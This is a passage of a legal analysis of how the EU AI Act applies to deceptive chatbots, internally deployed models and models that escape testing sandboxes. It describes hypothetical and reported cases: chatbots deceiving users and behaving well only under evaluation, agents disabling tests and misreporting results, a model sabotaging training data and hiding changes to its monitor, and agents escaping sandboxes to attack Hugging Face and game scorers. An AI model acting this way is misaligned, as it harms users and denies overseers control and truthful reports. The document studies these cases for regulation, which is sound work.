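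It's less clear what happens if the agent itself changes the purpose. Suppose a manager asks an office agent to arrange interviews with everyone who applied for a job, and the agent discards half of the applications to save time. Screening candidates is a high-risk use, but neither the manager nor the agent's provider intended it. Article 25 covers a change of purpose only if a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party makes it, and giving the agent a harmless instruction probably doesn't count. If it doesn't, the rejected applicants would have lost their chance of a job, and nobody would have owed them the protections for high-risk systems.

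## Does the ban on manipulative AI apply when nobody intended the manipulation?

The ban probably applies, as long as the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a provider may breach it without wanting to manipulate anyone. But the article also uses the word "purposefully", which could be read as requiring intent.

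Unlike the high-risk rules, the ban already applies, and it covers general-purpose systems as well as those built for a particular use. It doesn't cover systems outside the Act's scope, such as those used only for military purposes or developed and used solely for scientific research. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the article into four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

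- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

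There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

### A chatbot that learned to reassure people

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer questions about personal finance. During training, people rate its answers higher when it tells them their plans are safe. The chatbot learns to leave out warnings and to claim it has checked things it hasn't, though nobody at the company intended this.

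After the chatbot's release, a retired teacher asks it whether to put €40,000, most of her savings, into a bond. The chatbot replies that it has read the terms and that she can withdraw the money at any time. In fact, the bond charges a €25,000 penalty for withdrawing within ten years, and she has to pay it when her husband needs care and she withdraws the money.

The company meets the first condition because it sells the chatbot in the EU. A company that supplied only the underlying model wouldn't meet it, because the ban applies to AI systems, not models.

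The third condition depends on whether the false answer impaired her ability to decide. The Commission applies a consumer-law test of how the technique would affect an average person, who is reasonably well informed and observant. If a system tailors its answers to individuals, authorities can consider the effect on a particular person instead. The chatbot told her that it had already read the terms, which weakens any objection from the company that a careful saver would have read them herself. She would have left her savings in the bank if she had known about the penalty.

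The loss is surely significant for a pensioner. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects, but the effect on each person must be material. If the chatbot misled ten million people into paying €2 too much for a kettle, the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though they would lose €20 million in total.

### "Purposefully" and "the effect"

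The second condition is the hardest. On a strict reading, "purposefully" means that a person must have chosen the manipulative technique, while "the effect" only removes the need for that person to have intended the result. For example, a shop might program its chatbot to invent deadlines so that customers decide a little faster, without intending or expecting anyone to take out a ruinous loan to meet one. On this reading, the finance chatbot would escape the ban because nobody chose its technique.

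The Commission gives this reading some support by stating that the prohibitions should be "interpreted narrowly", since they carry the highest fines.

Even so, it rejects the strict reading. It treats subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as three separate types, so "purposefully" doesn't apply to deception. On this reading, the finance chatbot could count as deceptive because it gives false information, whether or not anyone intended the deception. This reading is grammatically possible but not required, because "purposefully" could also modify "deceptive" in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

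Even if the law does require a purpose, the Commission concludes that the AI system itself can pursue the objective of distorting behaviour, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives. In the article's wording, the system rather than the provider "deploys" the techniques.

Under Recital 29, the ban can apply even if the provider or deployer lacks "the intention to cause significant harm" (quoted in Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, 2026). But a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them, as the shop that invents deadlines does. The recital therefore rules out the excuse that a company meant well, but not necessarily the excuse that it didn't know its system was manipulating people.

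The recital also excludes distortion caused by "factors external to the AI system" and outside the control of the provider or deployer. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in her personal life that the provider can't know about. A habit the chatbot learned from the company's own ratings isn't external. If a fraudster had planted false terms on a web page the chatbot read, the cause would be external. The company might still be responsible, because the Commission excludes only factors that a provider couldn't control or reasonably foresee, and planting text for AI systems to read is a well-known trick.

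### Techniques that nobody designed

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban on manipulation also covers systems that learn in training to manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission explains that a system might learn this because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because the people who judge its answers give manipulative ones good ratings. The second explanation closely fits the finance chatbot. A system may likewise learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance.

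Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Ordinary hallucinations, meaning falsehoods that a model produces without anyone intending them, may also fall outside it. This is more likely if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive matters such as health or elections.

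The company would therefore argue that its chatbot had hallucinated. One conversation can't show whether that's true, but comparing many might. Suppose investigators ask the chatbot about 500 risky investments, with the customer sounding neutral in half of the questions and clearly hoping to hear that her plan is safe in the other half. If the chatbot hides the risk from 2% of the neutral customers and 40% of the hopeful ones, its mistakes aren't random. It gives false answers more often when they are likely to win the approval it learned to seek.

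### How careful does the provider have to be?

Under the Commission's reading, the provider's care matters more than its intent. The Commission considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures against it. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water, and some suffer heart attacks. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend this, because it failed to take precautions against a foreseeable danger.

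The finance company could have foreseen its problem, since the guidelines describe how training on human ratings can go wrong. Its defence would be weak if it had never tested whether the chatbot hid risks from hopeful customers, and stronger if it had run good tests but the chatbot had recognised them as tests and answered honestly. A model's ability to recognise tests could therefore hide its misbehaviour and also protect its provider, unless the provider had reason to distrust the results.

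The guidelines aren't binding, so a court might not accept this approach. Article 5 could be stricter than the Commission thinks, because it contains no explicit exception for careful providers, or more lenient, if "purposefully" requires a human decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under the article.

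The Commission probably has the better argument on learned techniques. If the ban covered only deliberate manipulation, a company could reduce its legal risk by knowing less about its own chatbot. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted to reward ignorance, especially since they wrote the ban to cover effects as well as objectives.

### Deceived users and deceived overseers

The ban protects people whose decisions a system distorts, so it fits the retired teacher's case much better than a case where a model deceives its developers. The Commission nevertheless gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. The Commission considers such deception particularly dangerous because it defies human oversight, and writes that the system "may be prohibited" if significant harm is reasonably likely.

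Suppose the finance chatbot gave clear warnings only when it detected a test, and the company's testers approved its release as a result. Read literally, the article could apply, because the testers were misled into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision harmed customers.

But the deception happened before the company placed the chatbot on the market, and the company would be both the victim and the offender. If the company knew about the trick, the chatbot hadn't deceived it. If it couldn't have known, the Commission's foreseeability test would probably excuse it. If it should have known but didn't, an authority could more easily base its case on the customers the chatbot misled than on the company.

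Often the harm doesn't come from the deceived person's decision. The office model described earlier hid from its supervisor that it had opened files outside its task. Any harm would come from opening the files, and the supervisor only let the model continue. A lawyer could call letting it continue a decision, but that stretches the meaning of the word.

The ban is easier to apply when the overseer works for a customer. A recruiter who trusts an agent's false report may approve a shortlist she would otherwise have rejected, and applicants with career breaks may lose their chance of a job. The article covers harm to "another person", so the ban could apply if the harm to those applicants is significant.

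The duty to assess systemic risks is more useful to a developer's own testers, because under the Code it includes loss of control as well as harmful manipulation. But that duty covers only the most advanced models. A smaller model that deceives its testers and then does harm without influencing anyone's decision may fall outside both the ban and the duty.

### What disclosure adds

Article 50 requires the finance chatbot to make clear that it is a machine. *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker's analysis of the Commission's 12 November 2026 guidelines on that article, points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true. The company could comply fully and the chatbot could still falsely tell the teacher that it had read the terms.

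Article 50 is more useful when a system pretends to be human. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a flat, and it poses as her when contacting a landlord because landlords answer people faster. The landlord loses nothing, so the ban on manipulation doesn't apply, but the agent's provider may have breached Article 50, which requires no proof of harm. Under the new guidelines, agents must disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Calling the agent an "assistant" isn't enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is lower than for a prohibited practice.

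A company can't avoid the ban simply by displaying a notice. The Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines that visible notices reduce the risk of deception, but adds that some techniques may still distort people's behaviour. Similarly, under the new guidelines, labelling an unlawful deep fake doesn't make it lawful.

### Would a different definition work better?

Much of the uncertainty comes from words the Act leaves undefined. While legislators were still negotiating the Act, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed defining deception as an AI system intentionally creating a false impression of its goals, capabilities, operations or effects to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Their examples included a system that temporarily changes its behaviour under evaluation.

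They wanted to judge a system's intent by what it does, without assuming that it thinks as people do. Under one account they cite, a system aims for an outcome if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can recognise when the outcome happens;
- it predicts that its action will lead to the outcome;
- the outcome is advantageous to it.

The legislators didn't adopt the definition, and the final Act doesn't define manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the proposal may have influenced the Commission. The Commission's example of a system that behaves well only under evaluation is almost word for word the one Franklin and colleagues used, with the same reference to a 2020 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution.

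Their definition would have helped with deceived overseers, because it would cover a distorted understanding even if no decision followed. But it refers to a "user", which might not include a developer's testers. It would also have made the finance chatbot harder to catch. The chatbot could have answered honestly, but when it reassures the teacher, it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, without predicting anything about approval. Because the Act includes effects, authorities don't have to determine whether the chatbot made such a prediction.

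Lasser-Chere and colleagues criticise the Act from the opposite direction. They argue that "deploys" treats the system as a strategic actor, and that "purposefully" applies the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind to a statistical process. They think this wording leads authorities to ask what the system intended, and would rather authorities ask what patterns of output it produced and who configured it. They suggest replacing the article's wording with "output-effect analysis".

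This criticism is right that the word "purposefully" gives a company the obvious defence that its software has no purposes. But it leaves out the article's words "or the effect of", which already allow most of the analysis it calls for. Investigators don't need a theory of the chatbot's mind to compare the answers it gives neutral customers with those it gives hopeful ones. The wording also doesn't shift responsibility to the machine, because fines under the Act fall on providers and deployers, not AI systems.

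Deleting "purposefully" would remove the company's defence, but authorities would then need another way to distinguish manipulation, as in the finance chatbot's case, from accident, as when a chatbot occasionally gets a bond's terms wrong. The law could do this without referring to anyone's intentions by requiring that the misleading answers follow a systematic pattern. The Code of Practice already uses "systematically" in its definition of deception.

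## Does the Act apply to a model used only inside the company that built it?

It depends on where the company uses the model and what for. The Act covers an AI system that a company builds for its own use in the EU, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only if the model is placed on the market. The argument that in-house use can count as placing on the market rests mainly on Recital 97, which isn't binding. If a company uses a model only in California and nobody in Europe uses the results, the model is probably outside the Act.

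### Harm without a sale

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model itself without releasing it to outsiders. This stage can last months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in his legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026). He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

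AI companies use these models partly to build the next ones. Suppose a company has a model sort 200,000 training examples for its successor. The model has picked up an aim its developers didn't intend, and it quietly discards 3,000 examples that would have taught the successor to admit mistakes. The company sells the successor, which hides its mistakes from customers, but never sells the model that caused the problem.

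OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) quotes this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

### What the definitions cover

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act as amended in July 2026 has the same wording.

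Under Article 3(11), a company can put a system into service "for own use in the Union" without having any customers. But placing a system or model on the market, under Article 3(9) and (10), requires supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which suggests that somebody outside the company receives it.

Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model can therefore be more capable than anything on sale and not legally be a general-purpose model. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that these definitions leave a gap, because the model duties are written for released models, while the models that got out of control in 2026 were still in internal testing.

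Recital 97 points partly in the other direction. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it covers four situations:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
- The model duties should not apply if the company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to third parties, and people's rights are not affected.
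- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

The European Commission reads the third point as a limit on the second. According to its published answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for internal processes covers only models without systemic risk. A company could reply that the "relevant" obligations are those that apply once a model is on the market. The Commission's reading is more natural, because the sentence about systemic risk comes directly after the exception. But even if the exception is unavailable, the company has obligations only if the underlying rule applies to its model.

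### When the Act covers an internal system

Pistillo's simplest argument relies on the words "own use" in Article 3(11). Suppose an American company builds a coding agent on an unreleased model and gives it to the engineers in its Dublin office. The company has supplied a system for its own use in the EU, and nothing in the definition of an AI system requires the users to be outsiders. Article 3(11) also requires the company to supply the system for its intended purpose, which it has done if it built the agent for internal coding. The argument is convincing because it relies only on the plain wording of a binding article, but it doesn't work if all the engineers who use the agent are in California.

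Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market", under which letting staff use a model at work might count. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, defines a commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context". A 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes goods for use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading may stretch the natural meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Blue Guide also normally treats a product that a company makes for its own use as not placed on the market.

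The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give the broad reading better support. As Pistillo notes, their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". The example presumably has to be read with Recital 97, so it would not cover every internal use of an ordinary model.

Another argument is that the company is a deployer. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, and a company that uses its own agent in Dublin fits this description.

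Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it could apply even if nobody in Europe uses the agent itself. If the agent works out a better training method in California and the company's Dublin office applies it, the Act might cover the agent.

These arguments mostly concern AI systems, though, not models. Bringing an internal system under the Act adds hardly any duties by itself, because a coding or research agent normally isn't high-risk. The duties that would make a company look for scheming are those for models with systemic risk.

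### From the system to the model

Recital 97 could bring a model used only inside the company under the Act, because it treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts a system containing it into service. Companies rarely use a bare model for serious work. To write software or run experiments, a model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's files, and a model with these is usually part of an AI system. The European Commission also considers that an AI agent will typically be a system, because it usually has some form of interface. So if the company puts an agent into service in Dublin, the model inside it would count as placed on the market, and the systemic-risk duties would apply. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the broad reading of "placing on the market".

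He adds that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would oddly cover a company's internal systems that use narrow, less capable models but not those that use the most capable ones. This is a fair point, although a court could avoid the problem by applying the Act to the systems and dropping only the duties for models.

The argument's main weakness is that the rule about integration is in a recital. The Court of Justice held in the cheese case that nobody can use a recital to depart from the articles. The company would argue that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, and that a recital can't add it.

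The Commission could answer that the recital only explains what placing on the market means. That answer works well for a company that sells a chatbot, because its customers get the use of the model, but less well when only the company's own staff use the model, since nobody else receives anything. The Commission's position is plausible, but a company could make a serious case against it.

### Is building the next model research?

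A company that uses a model to develop better models might also claim a research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption hard to claim for a general-purpose model, because if the model also reviews contracts, for example, research isn't its only purpose.

The research also has to be scientific. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo compares the Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to lie so that researchers can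 study lying would be scientific. Using an agent to speed up the training of the next commercial model would be product-oriented, and so not exempt under Article 2(6).

The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but the research done with it is purely scientific. The EU's data protection law also treats scientific research as a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose seems a better test than size, but it isn't always clear. A study of how models learn might start as basic science and become part of a product a year later.

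Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as covering work on the model, such as training it and comparing designs, but not work the company does with the model once it is in service internally.

A company can use a model for its own work while still developing it. Anthropic reported that it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while late training was still under way. Such a company could argue that all its internal use was part of development. Article 3(63) gives this argument some support, because it excludes models used for research before release without requiring that research be their only use. Only Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole" purpose of research. Under the article's wording alone, a little research might be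 enough to keep a model out of the definition, even if the model wrote most of the company's software. A court would probably prefer the recital's narrower version, because the article's wording could exclude almost any unreleased model.

### From pre-training to retirement

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties begin with pre-training under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The duties continue through all later development, including changes after release. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission repeated this view in September 2026, telling her that the systemic-risk duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

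Taken literally, this covers a model that a company never releases, because such a model also has a pre-training run and a retirement. The European Commission also tells providers to notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk, rather than when they start selling the model. Article 55(1)(b), which is binding, includes risks from a model's development.

However, the Commission's statement explains how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers, not which models it covers, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops the model and places it on the market. Recital 97 contains the same condition, since the model duties should apply "once" the model is on the market. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which implies a later release.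 The lifecycle reading therefore probably covers the period before a model's release, but not a model that stays in-house, unless in-house use itself counts as placing on the market.

Even this narrower version is hard to reconcile with Article 3(63). On the first day of pre-training, a model is still in development and not on the market, so it isn't a general-purpose model under the definition. One solution is that release triggers the duties, which then also cover everything the company did beforehand. A company that releases a model in October would have to be able to show that it was already assessing the risks in January.

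That solution gives companies a reason to be careful with any model they expect to sell. It is much less useful for stopping a model that misbehaves before release, because in January the company may not know whether it will ever release the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

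California's SB 53 is clearer than the Act. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models, whether or not they sell them. Huxiu suggests that laws may eventually recognise a "quasi-provider", a company that has duties while it is still training and testing a model. The EU's legislators could have added a similar rule in the 2026 Omnibus, but Article 2(1)(a) still ties the model duties to placing a model on the market.

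### An unreleased model that writes code for a product sold in the EU

Suppose an American company has an unreleased model that exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. Its engineers use an agent built on the model to write 80% of the code for an accounting program, which the company sells in the EU. The agent sometimes disables a test that its code has failed, then reports that the code passed. The company ships an update with a fault that corrupts the invoices of 2,000 customers.

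If some of the engineers work in Dublin, the Act probably applies. The company has put the agent into service for its own use in the EU, so under Recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes doesn't apply, because the model poses systemic risk. The company should therefore have tested for this kind of deception and reduced the risk.

Even with a weaker model, the company would struggle to use the exception. It could argue that the agent is not essential because the engineers would manage without it, but that is hard to believe if the agent writes 80% of the code. Losing the exception would matter less with a weaker model, though, because ordinary models have no safety duties.

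If all the engineers are in California, the case for applying the Act is much weaker. European customers run code that the agent wrote, so Article 2(1)(c) might cover the agent as a system. But that provision doesn't mention models, and the agent isn't high-risk. To apply the model duties, the Commission would have to rely on its guidelines and argue that writing code for European customers counts as placing the model on the EU market. If that argument failed, the company could avoid the duties by taking the agent away from its Dublin engineers, even though faulty updates would endanger its customers just as much.

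### A model used only for research in the United States

Suppose the company uses the model only to design experiments and improve its training methods. Only staff in the United States use it, and the results stay there. The model is almost certainly outside the Act, however capable it is, because the company hasn't placed anything on the EU market or put anything into service in the EU, and nobody in the EU uses the output. The company therefore doesn't need the exemption for scientific research, and the word "always" in Recital 97 can't extend the Act to a place where its articles don't apply.

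This is true even for the model that discarded 3,000 training examples. But once the company sells the successor in the EU, it has to assess the successor's systemic risks "including their sources", and sabotage by the older model is one such source. So the company should check what the older model did to the training data.

The AI Office might also learn about the research model from the company's paperwork. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must describe how they intend to develop a released model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. The Office could then ask how the company supervises the research model. The company could still run the research model as it likes, as long as it dealt with the effects on the released model.

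If the American staff send the results to Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) may cover the research agent, but again this adds few duties unless the Act also covers the model.

### An internal predecessor of a released model

In the third case, the company finishes pre-training a model in January and gives an early version to its American staff in April. In June, the early version changes the settings of a program that monitors it, then hides the change. The company trains the model further and releases the result in the EU in October.

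Under the Commission's guidelines, the early version and the released version are the same model, even though the company trained it further over the summer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that any further development by the original provider after the large pre-training run belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A big enough modification creates a new model only when another company makes it. The original company's duties therefore cover the months of internal use, and it has to take the June incident into account when it assesses the model.

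The result would be different if the early model came from a separate pre-training run. Suppose the company had used an older model to write training examples for the new one. The older model would have its own lifecycle, so releasing the new model wouldn't bring the older one under the Act. As with the research model, the company would only have to consider how the older model had affected the one it was selling.

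The lifecycle reading also depends on the release going ahead, because it extends the duties back from the release to the model's development. If the company decides after the June incident that the model is too deceptive to sell, but its staff in the United States keep using it to build other models, the company may not owe the Commission any account of it. Yet the company would have to account for the whole development of a much less deceptive model if it sold that model in the EU.

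## Does the Act apply when a model escapes from a test?

The Act probably applies if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped. If the company had never released the model, the wording of the Act gives the authorities little basis for applying it, although the European Commission says it can act once an escape affects the EU market. By mid-October 2026, no court had ruled on the question.

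### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off some of their safeguards so they would show their full abilities, and ran them in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents began escaping on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests, and it disclosed it the next day.

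Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to customers that month. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The research model did most of the damage.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, so the details are less certain than they may seem from the numbers.

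The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. OpenAI describes them as searching for the solutions online, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

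The incident resulted from both the test set-up and misalignment. OpenAI had given the agents tasks they couldn't solve and a shared software service that they could use to escape. On 5 July, its staff discovered that agents had taken control of this service, but the cyber tests resumed two days later, after some repairs.

A bad set-up doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company, though. According to METR, they joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and found that its training had rewarded similar shortcuts. The behaviour was reward hacking, and it involved some deception, since agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. But OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers, so the incident is weak evidence of scheming.

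### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. Each time, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly and left the connection open. Anthropic's models therefore didn't have to break out of anything:

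- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
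- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

At first, Anthropic considered the three incidents it knew of closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they pursued their task recklessly.

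The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

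So both explanations apply here too, although the faulty set-up mattered more than at OpenAI. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the connection had been closed as intended. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. Soares reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. The set-up was at fault because it allowed the model to reach real companies' systems. The model also seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do, but after Anthropic's change of mind, it would be rash to treat that apparent misjudgment as the whole explanation.

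### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts purely scientific research. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by Apollo Research. This second exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and companies that rely on it must still obey other EU law, such as data protection rules.

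According to Recital 25 of the AI Act, the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The recital also applies the exemption in Article 2(8) to "product-oriented" work, so a company can use the exemption when testing a model it hopes to sell.

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the company releases the model or puts it into service. The one in Article 2(6) has no such end point and makes no exception for real-world testing. If a company built a model purely to study how agents cooperate, the model would stay outside the Act even if it escaped and attacked a hospital.

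The Act covers a model that loses the exemption in Article 2(8) only if the model also meets the conditions in Article 2(1). For general-purpose models, the only condition is that the provider places them on the EU market. Similarly, if a city charges drivers to park in the centre but exempts delivery vans, the driver of a van that loses its exemption still owes nothing for parking in the suburbs.

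### Is an escape a test in real-world conditions?

Under Article 3(57), testing in real-world conditions means temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. A typical example is a company that lets its AI recruitment agent sort real applications for two months before putting it on sale. The Act's rules for such tests include approval by an authority and the consent of the people involved.

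OpenAI's test doesn't fit this definition well. The company wanted the agents to stay in a simulation, and it was measuring how dangerous they were, not whether they complied with the Act. The consent rules also make little sense for an escape, since a company can't ask the victim's permission for an attack it didn't plan.

On the other hand, the agents were still working on OpenAI's tasks when they entered Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's intention to keep them in the sandbox made no difference to Hugging Face. If only the company's plans matter, a company that builds its sandbox carelessly gets the same exemption as one that builds it well. This is a good reason to want a different rule, but the argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on the purpose of the test.

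Anthropic's tests are closer to the definition because they ran on the real internet from the start, though by mistake. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is closer still. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. But the institute is a British government body, not the provider, and it wasn't checking compliance with EU law.

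Even if an escape counted as real-world testing, the Commission would gain little. The definition of real-world testing covers AI systems, not models, and the detailed rules concern high-risk systems, which a hacking agent normally isn't. The duty to look for loss of control would still depend on whether the company had placed the model on the market.

### Has the company put an escaped model into service?

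A company puts a system into service by supplying it for use, but OpenAI did not supply the agents to Hugging Face, their victim. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

An escape doesn't seem to count as placing the model on the market either. The developer may have to pay for damage the escaped model causes, but it hasn't supplied the model to the people affected.

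The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might also count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. But Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market. If testing a model placed it on the market, no test of a model would ever be exempt. The Commission would have a better case if a company's staff in the EU had also used the model for ordinary work.

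Gianmarco Gori, the legal scholar who spoke to Soares, traces the problem to the Act's design as "product legislation". Its main concepts describe what a company does with a product, but when a model escapes, the company hasn't deliberately done anything with it. He compares the Act with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a company to say it didn't want the model to escape, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

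The second approach would suit these incidents much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both have taken more precautions. But in liability law, the manufacturer raises the question of precautions as a defence, whereas under the AI Act it may determine whether the company had any duties at all.

### An escape that affects the EU market

The Commission's broadest argument is based on the effects of an escape. For *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and a Commission official replied anonymously. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents with AI agents, quotes the official in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official said the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects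 the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Hugging Face incident also affected customers in the EU.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, puts it a little more strongly. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Both he and the official treat the effect on the market as decisive.

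The Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the effects matter, since a virus is dangerous whether or not anyone has sold it. But laboratories have to follow safety rules before anything leaks, while by the official's account there is no enforcement during the testing phase.

The wording of the Act doesn't support this argument very well. Article 3(65) includes an impact on the Union market in its definition of systemic risk, which determines what risks a provider must assess, but such an impact isn't one of the conditions in Article 2(1) that determine whether the provider has duties at all. The closest condition, in Article 2(1)(c), is that a system's output is used in the EU. That condition applies only to AI systems, not models, and a company whose servers an agent attacks isn't using the agent's output in any normal sense.

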